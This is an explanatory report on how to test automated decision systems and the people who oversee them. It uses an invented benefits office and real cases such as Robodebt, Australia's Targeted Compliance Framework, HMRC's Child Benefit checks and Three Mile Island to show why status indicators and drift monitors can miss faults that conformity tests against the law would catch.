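# Testing whether automated decision systems, and the people who oversee them, perform as intended

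## Automated decision systems and the people who check them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a recommendation or score used to make one. Public bodies use these systems to calculate benefits and choose which claims to investigate, banks use them to score loan applicants, and employers use them to sort job applications. Someone is usually assigned to check the output, and institutions tend to treat that person as the safeguard. Testing shows an institution how often the software is wrong and how often the checker misses the error.

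### From fixed rules to language models

The simplest systems are calculators. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian government agencies, gives the example of a program that works out a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. Programmers wrote its rules by hand, and the same inputs always give the same answer.

A learned model instead gets its rules from past cases with known results, which its developers supply. A training procedure extracts the patterns that went with each result, and the model uses them to score new cases. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing one on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model helps to pick claims for review, and staff make every decision that follows. The score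 still affects who goes through a review, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the department's tools, found that only 21 per cent of reviews turn up a payment error.

More recently, agencies have begun using language models, the technology behind chatbots, to draft recommendations. Nevada chose one from Google for appeals over unemployment benefits. Under the plan described by Fortune (2024), the system would summarise hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend approval or denial, and a person would make the final decision. The rollout was then delayed because the system was less accurate than the state wanted, according to an Associated Press story in Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). An agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes to an appeal.

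Governments define automated decision systems differently. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that produce scores, summaries, recommendations or data matches, even where an officer makes the final decision. It excludes systems that only perform calculations or apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. That exclusion is sensible for a directive about replacing human judgment, but it leaves out too much for testing, because a calculator with a wrong formula can underpay everyone the formula covers every month. The Australian guide includes calculators, as does *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions.

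A system's provider is the organization that builds or supplies it, and its deployer is the organization that uses it on people. In Nevada, Google is the provider and the state's employment department is the deployer. An agency that writes its own software is both. The distinction matters because the deployer, not the provider, deals with claimants, yet it often cannot inspect the software, which the provider can usually change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that an agency remains responsible for a system it buys.

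### One decision, link by link

In this invented example, a benefits office issues 10,000 decisions a month through an automated system. The law entitles each claimant to 600 a month, minus half the amount by which their average monthly earnings over the last three months exceed 200. One claimant earned 300, 300 and 600 in those months. Her average is 400, which is 200 over the threshold, so she loses 100 and should receive 500.

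Several steps connect that law to her bank account. Officials turn the law into policy, analysts turn the policy into a specification (the written list of rules the software has to apply), and programmers turn the specification into code. The code uses data about the claimant to produce an output, which a reviewer may check before the payment arrives or fails to arrive. A fault at any step can leave her with the wrong amount.

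The first fault can arise before anyone writes software. If a policy manual is out of date or narrower than the statute, a system built from it applies the same mistake to everyone. Some statutes also allow discretion, with words such as "may" or "fit and proper person", and a fixed rule removes it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to label each rule with the section of the Act it comes from, so that someone can later compare the two.

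If the analyst at the invented office writes "latest month's earnings" where the law has a three-month average, the system works from earnings of 600 instead of 400, deducts 200 from the claimant's benefit and pays her 400. If the specification is right but the programmer forgets the threshold, the system deducts half of 400, which is 200, and she again receives 400. Both faults produce the same letter, so nobody could tell from it which fault had occurred, or perhaps that either had. When the law changes, the system must also be able to run both the old and new versions of the rules, because the office may have to make backdated decisions.

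Bad data can make a decision wrong even when every rule is correct. If an employer reports one of the 300 payments twice, the claimant's average rises to 500 and her benefit falls to 450. Less obviously, two agencies may exchange records in which "income" or "spouse" means different things, or an online form may ask a question so narrow that the applicant leaves out an important fact. Bad data can affect a learned model more deeply because the model's rules themselves come from old data. If past decisions treated a group of people badly, the model can repeat that pattern.

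A system's output includes the reasons it gives for a decision as well as the decision itself. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns* reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that omitted findings in the veteran's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. A veteran with such a letter has less information for deciding whether to appeal, whether or not the decision was right.

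Human reviewers are supposed to catch earlier errors. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), a critical commentary on a US court ruling, describes a case where this did not happen. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They adopted the answers wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. The government argued in court that the chatbot had only supplied context. The court rejected this and, in May 2026, held the terminations unconstitutional. The case is extreme, because the staff had chosen the question themselves, and it concerned grants rather than benefits. Reviewers with better intentions may lack power. The EDPS recounts that when England's exam regulator standardised grades by algorithm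 in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The last consideration is the effect on the person, which depends on more than the size of the error. An underpayment corrected within a week is a nuisance, but a demand for money can ruin someone before it is corrected. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS sent automated notices to tens of thousands of residents, accusing them of wrongfully taking unemployment benefits. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them declared bankruptcy because they could not pay the alleged debt plus penalties and 400 per cent interest. The state finalised a $20 million settlement in 2024.

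Several links can also fail together, as in a recent and unusually well documented British case. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to families who live in the UK. In 2024 it began using Home Office travel records to find claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC knew the records had gaps, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). For instance, the records show intended travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records for signs that claimants were still working in the UK, which removed 12 per cent of the matches before any payment stopped.

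For the first full rollout, from August 2025, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use. It used temporary staff instead, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each one. People who had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned through Ireland, over the land border, showed up as possibly non-resident. Of the claims HMRC investigated, 38 per cent proved ineligible, compared with 54 per cent in the pilot. About 14,000 claims, or 59 per cent, either proved eligible or dropped out at the payroll check.

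The drop from 54 to 38 per cent does not isolate the effect of moving the check, because the Home Office matching had also changed and now reached back five years instead of one. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and it still estimates £60 million in gross savings from the rollout. But a check made after the suspension can only shorten an eligible family's loss of income, which an earlier check could have prevented. HMRC moved the check as an operational decision, without formally assessing the risk. When it resumed the exercise in March 2026, it put a payroll check back at the start and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments.

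### What human oversight means

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, an established criterion or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it, so having staff present is not enough. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The definition covers more than the person handling an individual case, and it applies equally well to systems that don't use machine learning, such as a payment calculator.

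The same paper divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. For example, a radiologist corrects an error in a machine-written report on one patient, or a reviewer at the invented office spots the payment of 400 and changes it to 500. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases by changing the system or the way people work with it. At the office, an analyst might notice that claimants with uneven earnings keep winning their appeals, trace this to the specification and have it rewritten. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a compliance officer finds that a rule has no basis in the Act and orders the office to stop applying it. One person can hold several of these roles, and a reviewer who cannot fix a problem can pass it to another layer.

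Some definitions of oversight are narrower. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because it considers this the last moment when a person can step in before the output takes effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) excludes the monitoring of system performance, although Baum and Langer, who co-wrote it, also signed the broader definition of 2026. The broader definition is more useful for testing. The reviewer who changes 400 to 500 has helped one claimant, but the next person with uneven earnings will get the same wrong figure unless somebody repairs the rule.

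Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for a reviewer to be effective, and all four apply to the benefits office. The first is causal power: if she changes the amount, the office must pay the new amount. The second is epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the case and the system to see that 400 is wrong. For that, she needs the three months of earnings in front of her. The third is self-control, which covers her freedom to act and her ability to stay attentive, which suffers when the work is long and dull. The fourth is fitting intentions. A reviewer whose manager rewards only speed may meet the first three conditions and still approve the letter without checking it properly.

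Even when all four conditions hold, she can still miss the error. The conditions describe someone who is in a position to catch a mistake, but an institution has to measure whether she does. The EDPS warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. Laws that require oversight differ in how much of this they specify.

### Two questions

Testing should establish whether the system decides correctly and whether anyone notices and corrects its mistakes. An institution can do well on one and badly on the other, so evidence of how accurate the system is does not show whether its mistakes are caught and corrected.

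Suppose the invented office's system gets 500 of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong, an error rate of 5 per cent. Reviewers who find and correct 400 of those errors leave 100 people with a wrong decision, while reviewers of the same system who correct only 50 leave 450. Suppose the provider then improves the software until only 200 decisions a month are wrong, but the reviewers have come to trust it and correct just 20 of them. That leaves 180 wrong decisions, more than the 100 left by the worse software and the attentive reviewers. This can happen in practice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

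Reviewers can also introduce errors. The office's system gets 9,500 decisions right, and if the attentive reviewers wrongly change even 1 per cent of them, they create 95 new errors. With the 100 errors they missed, that leaves 195 wrong decisions.

Michigan's health department recently began using an AI tool to check food-assistance payments before they go out. Its chief operating officer told state senators that the tool had done 17,500 case reads in three months and that, in about 1,500 of them, it had "caught" more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, Michigan Public reports. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the department what evidence it has that the tool works. The 17,500 figure shows only that the tool was used. The 1,500 figure is a count of flags, some of which may be mistaken, and it leaves out any errors the tool missed. To find out whether the tool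 works, someone would have to take a sample of the cases, including ones it did not flag, and independently work out what each payment should have been.

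## Why a normal status reading does not show that a system works

Michigan's 17,500 case reads are a status indicator, a signal that a component is running or that someone has carried out a step. Evidence of performance comes from comparing decisions with a reference standard, an independent judgment of what each decision should have been. At the invented benefits office, a report that the system issued all 10,000 decisions on time is a status indicator. If an experienced officer takes 200 of those decisions, works out each payment from the law without seeing the system's answer, and finds that 10 are wrong, her result is evidence of performance.

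The officer has to work from the law. If she worked from the programmers' specification, she would repeat the analyst's mistake of using the latest month's earnings, and her answers would match the system's wrong ones.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction between operational monitoring, which covers whether a system provides a consistent service, and functionality monitoring, which covers whether it continues to work as intended. The report uses "monitoring" for any measurement after a system goes live, so functionality monitoring can include real tests. It collects views from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It includes the complaint that people trying to measure performance lack good reference answers, because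 these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Status indicators don't need reference answers, which probably explains much of their appeal.

### What common indicators report

Most of the indicators on an institution's dashboard or in its compliance file concern the machine, the data or the oversight.

| Indicator | Subject | What a normal reading means | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
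| Uptime | Machine | The software responds | It responds with wrong amounts |
| Jobs completed | Machine | Decisions went out | Wrong decisions count the same as right ones |
| No open alerts | Machine | Nothing crossed a limit that someone set | Nobody set a limit for this fault |
| Drift statistic | Data | Recent data resemble earlier data | The law has changed, or the earlier decisions were wrong too |
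| "Reviewed" box | Oversight | Someone clicked it | The reviewer did not read the case |
| Training completed | Oversight | Staff took the course | Staff cannot spot an error in a real case |
| Override button | Oversight | The software accepts a changed decision | Managers discourage staff from using it |

Indicators of human oversight are the easiest to misread because they seem to describe someone's judgment. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override a category. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An inspector who checked only whether advisers had the authority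 to override the system would have found that they did and missed these obstacles.

An indicator can improve while oversight gets worse. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, staff were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices. The EDPS reports that many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Less careful checking would have raised the count of notices processed. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes Spatola's experiments, in which people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became less able to detect even obvious errors when it later went wrong. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

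The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* contains both status indicators and measurements. Some items cover whether users have had training, whether override buttons are easy to reach and whether the organisation records every override. Others cover whether it has defined measures such as an error detection rate, and whether it documents how accurately operators respond to simulated anomalies. An office could tick the measurement items too, even if its own results showed that reviewers miss most errors. The EDPS offers the checklist for self-assessment and warns that it is not a formal compliance tool.

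### The valve light at Three Mile Island

A well-known case of a misread status indicator occurred at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, raising the pressure to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal. A relief valve opened to let out steam and water, as designed. The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump stopped. Five seconds later the pressure had dropped to 2,205, the point at which the valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

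A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. However, the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

Over the next 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity. Other instruments showed signs of the leak. According to one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe beyond the valve meant that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe normally ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes, and one operator later told investigators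 that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it wasn't giving them any useful information.

Steam was also forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressurizer, a tank connected to it. The operators saw the water level in the tank rising, took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. Someone closed a backup valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. By then the top of the reactor core was above the water, and the core was badly overheated. If the operators had realised early on that the relief valve was open, they could have closed the backup valve and the accident would have been minor.

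The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the missing position indicator among the accident's root causes and comments that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". The light worked, but its designers had connected it to the command, so a fault anywhere between the command and the valve could not change the reading. The operators assumed that the valve had closed because the command had been sent.

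The same thing happened with the emergency water supply. An operator noted that its pumps were running, but valves on both lines were closed and no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. The delay turned out not to affect the outcome much. Lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light and nobody knows why he missed the other.

An institution can check its own indicators by asking where in the process each reading is taken and what could go wrong afterward. At the benefits office, a "payment issued" message appears before the money reaches the claimant's bank account. A "reviewed" box records a click, which would look the same whether the reviewer had worked through the three months of earnings or only glanced at the total.

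### Self-diagnosis and the proof test

Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective equipment, has a standard way of dealing with hidden faults. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the reasoning. Some failures are safe, such as one that shuts a plant down unnecessarily. A dangerous failure stops the protection from working when someone needs it, and may have no visible effect until then.

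Equipment can detect some dangerous failures itself, for example by continuously checking a circuit for a broken wire, but only those its designers gave it a way to detect. HSE calls the remaining dangerous failures "undetected", and the chance that the equipment has one grows until somebody looks for such failures and repairs any they find. Staff look for them with proof tests, in which they periodically make the protective function operate and check that it does its job.

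For one simple protective function, engineers use this approximation:

**average probability of failure on demand = (rate of undetected dangerous failures × test interval) / 2**

A "demand" is an occasion when the protection has to work. The calculation divides by two because a failure can happen at any point between tests, so on average the equipment has been out of action for half the interval when the next test finds the failure.

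Suppose the function suffers 0.1 undetected dangerous failures a year, or one every ten years. With yearly tests, the average probability that the protection fails when it is needed is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, or 5 per cent. Monthly tests cut the interval to one twelfth of a year and the probability to about 0.4 per cent. The equipment still fails just as often, but each failure stays hidden for less time on average.

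According to HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, the approximation holds only when probabilities are small, repairs are quick, and demands occur no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the tests. It also assumes that the test reveals every dangerous fault and that staff return the equipment to working order afterwards. At Three Mile Island, the valves on the emergency water lines that were closed during the accident had last been shut for a routine test two days earlier. According to IChemE, they were closed because they had not been reset properly.

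HSE illustrates incomplete testing with a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year. A full test every four years gives an average failure probability of 3.2 per cent. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects just over half of the failures, lowers this to 1.5 per cent. But even an hourly partial test could not lower it below 1.4 per cent, because only the full test can detect the remaining faults.

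The benefits office could make the same mistake by testing only claimants with steady earnings. Their latest month's earnings equal their three-month average, so the faulty specification produces the right payment and the tests would not reveal the fault, however many the office ran.

The formula for protective functions does not work for human reviewers. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that failures show up in tests before they show up in real demands. The office's system produces 500 wrong decisions a month, each of which is a demand on the reviewers, so with monthly tests the product is 500. If the reviewers stopped checking just after a test, hundreds of errors would get through before the next test, and the letters would still look normal.

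A reviewer's performance can also vary. She may catch most errors in the morning and few in the afternoon, or check more carefully if she knows a test is under way. The office therefore has to use many cases to estimate the share of errors she catches. Some of these cases may contain planted errors, which are deliberately wrong outputs with known right answers. A mechanic can replace a faulty valve, but retraining may not restore a reviewer's attention, or may restore it only briefly. Still, as with the valve, the office will not learn about a hidden weakness until someone tests for it.

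### What a drift monitor can miss

A drift monitor compares recent data with data from an earlier reference period and raises an alert if they differ enough. It is useful to banks and fraud teams because it gives them something to watch while they wait to learn whether a decision was right. Solozobov (2026) explains in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* that this wait may be 30 to 180 days for a fraud team and 12 to 36 months for a consumer lender.

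The population stability index (PSI), a common drift statistic, compares the share of cases in each band of values between the two periods. For each band, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. Identical distributions give a PSI of zero, and by a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.2 counts as drift.

Now suppose that Parliament raises the invented benefit from 600 to 620 a month and nobody updates the code. (An Australian welfare system had a comparable fault because its code was not updated.) Every claimant is now paid 20 too little. But the distributions of earnings and payments are the same as last month, so the PSI is zero for both. All 10,000 decisions are wrong, and the monitor raises no alert. An officer working from the new law would find the fault in the first case she checked.

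A learned model can fail in the same way if the relationship between the facts about people and their outcomes changes, which researchers call concept drift. For example, applicants with a certain income and debt may start defaulting more often, although the mix of applicants stays the same. Solozobov, an independent researcher, simulated this with 1.37 million loans made over 11 years by Lending Club, a US online lender. He changed the relationship between applicants' data and outcomes but left the data alone. The readings from his four monitors did not change, and could not have, because none of the monitors used the outcomes. He presents this as a check on a structural limit, not as a discovery. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that such monitors assume the data and the relationship often change together. If only the relationship changes, they cannot detect it.

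The alarm can also go off when the system is working correctly. Suppose the benefits office's code is correct and a rise in the minimum wage increases many claimants' earnings. Before the rise, 50 per cent of claimants earned under 200 a month, 40 per cent earned between 200 and 600, and 10 per cent earned more. Afterwards the shares are 30, 45 and 25 per cent. The three bands contribute about 0.10, 0.01 and 0.14 to the PSI, and the total of roughly 0.25 sets off the alarm even though every payment is still correct.

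Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues on supply-chain models in use, where every drift test was highly statistically significant but none of the results mattered operationally. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor that tracks whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens, and acknowledges that the monitor may raise an alarm even when the match improves.

Frequent checking adds to the problem. If the office ran a daily test on each of 20 data fields, and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would get one false alarm a day on average. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles and found that PSI gave frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 cases. Correcting statistically for the number of tests reduced false alarms, but often made real drift harder to detect. Without that correction, engineers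 may start to ignore the alerts or switch them off, much as the operator at Three Mile Island wanted to get rid of his alarm panel.

### Whether indicators can replace tests

The argument that they cannot has three premises:

1. Whether a decision is right depends on how it compares with what the law or the facts required.
2. A status indicator measures something else, such as whether the software ran, what data it received, what it produced or which steps staff recorded.
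3. All of those can look normal while the decisions are wrong.

A status reading can therefore be normal whether the system's decisions are right or wrong, so an institution cannot tell which they are from the reading alone.

The third premise is the questionable one. The unchanged code at the benefits office is one reason to doubt it, and a system that was wrong from its first day is another. That system's drift monitor would compare new decisions with earlier faulty ones and raise no alert as long as the same faults continued.

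An imperfect indicator can still be useful if it is linked closely enough to errors. A smoke alarm doesn't measure fire, for example, but it is useful because smoke and fire usually go together. An indicator can stand in for a test for a while, but only if someone has established the link by comparing the indicator with actual performance, and someone must then check that the link still holds. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) makes this comparison by examining how well its alarm threshold separates periods of stable performance from unstable ones. Solozobov notes that some methods can estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence scores, but that they break down under severe drift, when an institution would most need them.

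I think the best objection to relying on tests is that they are expensive, cover only a sample of decisions, and soon go out of date. If an officer needs half an hour to work out each payment, checking 200 decisions takes 100 hours. A sample of that size would still have about a two-in-three chance of missing a fault that affects 20 of the 10,000 monthly decisions. If the office tests once a quarter and a faulty update arrives the day after a test, about 30,000 decisions could go out before the next test. A monitor covers every case every day at little extra cost. Rao and colleagues add that tests before a system goes live mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the conditions of real use.

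The objection is correct, and it is a good reason to have monitors, which fill some but not all of the gaps that tests leave. Suppose a large employer's payroll feed breaks and its workers' earnings arrive as zero, so the system pays each of them the full 600. A drift monitor could detect the jump in zeros the next day, while a quarterly test might come three months later. Similarly, when Solozobov degraded the applicants' data in his experiment, the PSI for that data rose by as much as 1.84. But the same monitor would never detect the missed increase to 620, which a test would find immediately.

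The easier method may also replace the other. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues named the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to get, and Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. A dashboard can suffer from both if it shows whatever the software already records and managers then set targets for those numbers.

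The participants did not agree on how often to monitor or re-evaluate a system, or on whether to do so on a schedule or in response to particular events. The benefits office would need to do both. When the monitor raises an alarm, an officer should pull a sample of the affected cases and work out the payments by hand. The office should also test the system after a change in the law or the software, and again after a fixed number of months, even if every indicator looks normal, because some faults will never set off an alarm.

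## Testing whether a system follows the law it is meant to apply

A conformity test checks whether a system applies the law, policy or specification that its builders meant it to apply. For example, an officer might work out a payment from the law and compare it with the system's result. These tests suit decisions that written rules settle, such as the amount of a benefit or whether an applicant is old enough to claim it.

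Validation tests whether a system's outputs are right for the people and the purpose it serves. A model that picks benefit claims for review may follow its specification exactly, use only data that the law allows, and still pick the wrong claims. Legal rules alone can't show which claims contain errors, so staff have to investigate some of them.

The result of a conformity test depends on which document the tester uses. At the invented benefits office, the system that uses the latest month's earnings passes when tested against the analyst's specification but fails when tested against the Act. Software teams tend to test against the specification because it is written for them, but passing shows only that the programmers did what the analyst asked.

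A system can also pass a test against the Act and become unlawful later without any change to the software. That happened at the invented office when Parliament raised the benefit to 620 and nobody updated the code.

### From the statute to a set of test cases

The tester first traces each condition in the Act to the business rule in the specification that expresses it, and then to the lines of code that carry out the rule. For the invented benefit, she traces four elements: the base amount of 600, the three-month average, the threshold of 200 and the deduction of one half. If a condition has no rule, the software leaves out part of the law. She then works backwards from the code to the Act to find rules that no condition supports. Such a rule may be a harmless one that keeps the software running, or it may be a restriction that Parliament never enacted.

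Next she writes test cases on both sides of every threshold and works out the answers from the Act. Claimants with steady monthly earnings of 198, 200 and 202 should receive 600, 600 and 599. It also helps to include cases that distinguish one fault from another. The claimant with uneven earnings received 400 instead of 500 under both the faulty specification and the forgotten threshold, so her case alone can't show the office which fault it has. A

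 claimant who earned 400 in each of the three months should also receive 500. She would receive the correct amount under the faulty specification, because her latest month equals her average, but only 400 if the code omits the threshold.

Time limits are also thresholds, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a faulty time limit in Australia's system of penalties for job seekers who miss appointments or other required tasks. People whose payments were suspended had four weeks to reconnect with employment services before losing the payments altogether. The four weeks should have started with the notice telling them to reconnect, but the software counted from the earlier notice that they had missed a requirement, so they had two fewer days to reconnect.

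Suppose the two notices go out on 1 and 3 March. The software cancels the payment on 29 March, although she has until 31 March. A test case in which she reconnects on 30 March exposes the fault, but one in which both notices go out on the same day does not, because both ways of counting then give the same date.

Where a statute says that an official "may" do something, the tester needs at least two cases with the same facts. In one the official decides to act, and in the other she decides not to. In both cases, the software has to wait for her decision and then carry it out.

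After these constructed cases, the office can run the old and new processes in parallel. Both handle the same real cases, but only the old one affects payments, and staff explain every difference between the results. If the law raises the benefit from 600 to 620, each existing claimant's payment should rise by exactly 20, so a payment that stays the same or rises by 30 suggests an error. Real cases are useful because they contain combinations of circumstances that no tester thought of, but parallel running cannot detect a fault that both processes share.

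The office then keeps the test cases and reruns them all after any change to the law, policy, data or code. Programmers call this regression testing, which is meant to catch repairs that break something else. In 2023 the department responsible for the Australian penalty system repaired two faults that had kept job seekers in the system's harshest phase for too long. The repair introduced a third fault, which led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 people. *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review by the consulting firm Deloitte, attributes this partly to tangled code and partly to how the department followed its regression testing procedures.

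### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

In Robodebt, the specification itself departed from the law. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. Under social security law, a person's entitlement for a fortnight depended on her income in that fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, up to a year. The scheme divided that total by the number of fortnights and treated the average as her income in each one. If the average was higher than the income she had reported, the system calculated a debt, and she had to show that the debt was wrong.

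Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other 13, and truthfully reports earning nothing. Averaging spreads her 13,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights and gives her an income of 500 dollars in each, including the 13 in which she had none.

For simplicity, suppose that the benefit ignores the first 100 dollars of fortnightly income and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that. An income of 500 dollars a fortnight would therefore reduce her benefit by 200 dollars. The system calculates that she was overpaid by 200 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and owes 2,600 dollars, although she actually owes nothing.

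Using this woman's case as a test would have exposed the fault. The tester would work out from the Act that she owes nothing, the system would return a debt of 2,600, and the test would fail before anyone sent a letter. Her situation is not unusual, since people often claim unemployment benefits because they have just lost a job.

Other test cases would not have revealed the error. A person who claims all year and earns 500 every fortnight also has an annual income of 13,000, and averaging gives the right answer for her. Uneven earnings do not always reveal the error either. If she earns 400 and 600 in alternate fortnights, she should lose 150 and then 250, an average of 200, which is the same as the system's figure. If she earns nothing and 1,000 in alternate fortnights, she should lose nothing and then 450, an average of 225, so the system deducts too little and the error is in her favour.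 The large false debts arise when people work for part of the year and claim for the rest, so the test has to include such cases.

Averaging earnings is lawful in some places and unlawful in others, so a tester cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether a calculation is lawful. The Act at the invented benefits office requires averaging, and a system there that used each month's earnings separately would fail a conformity test.

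In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt calculated by averaging was not valid. A Royal Commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. In a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, it concluded that automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm. It also pointed to missing or neglected design frameworks and the suppression of concerns. An officer who looked at this woman's payslips would have seen 13 fortnights without pay, but one told to check only the division would have approved the debt.

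### From "must" to "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets its policy and runs its main IT system, and another agency, Services Australia, decides on financial penalties. Job seekers who repeatedly miss required tasks move into a penalty zone. There, a first failure costs them one week's payment and a second costs them two. After a third, they lose the payment altogether, have to apply again, and wait four weeks before it can restart.

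Until April 2022, the law stated that an official "must" impose the penalty if they found that someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. The official recorded the failure, and the software cancelled the payment automatically. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was the appropriate response. The government's explanatory material gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

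Neither agency changed the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse. The officials did not consider the further question themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations contrary to law. Four test cases, each for a third failure in the penalty zone, show what changed.

| Case | Law before April 2022 | Law from April 2022 | What the system did |
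|---|---|---|---|
| Official accepts the excuse | Payment continues | Payment continues | Payment continued |
| No excuse, official thinks cancellation appropriate | Payment stops | Payment stops | Payment stopped |
| No excuse, official thinks cancellation inappropriate | Payment stops | Payment continues | Payment stopped |
| No excuse, official has not yet considered the penalty | Payment stops | Payment continues until someone decides | Payment stopped |

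The system passes all four cases under the old law and fails the last two under the new one. A tester could not have entered the third case, because the software had no option to record a decision not to cancel. Deloitte found no evidence that anyone had ever built one.

Published counts of the people affected differ. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* gives 985 cancellations affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, so some people lost their payment more than once. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that the department illegally cancelled the benefits of 1,009 people. That figure equals the 964 plus 45 people who lost payments in late 2024 under a different provision, after the department had decided to pause cancellations under that provision.

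The 1,009 figure is a count of people, and the number of cancellations was at least 1,030. Of those people, 964 lost payments without the decision that the law required, and 45 lost theirs because the department failed to enforce its own pause. The department could have tested the pause by running a case that would normally end in cancellation and checking that the payment continued.

Neither count includes everyone who may have lost a payment unlawfully under the provision with the four-week limit. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) notes concerns about that group and cites a Guardian analysis that found more than 300,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* responds that a large majority of people who did not reconnect reported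 having a job three months later, so many of them may not have suffered a loss. Whether they did affects how much compensation the department owes, but doesn't make the cancellations lawful.

### Why routine checks missed the change

The missing discretion went unnoticed for 17 months, until external lawyers raised it in September 2023 while advising the department on another matter. The department took almost ten more months to stop the cancellations.

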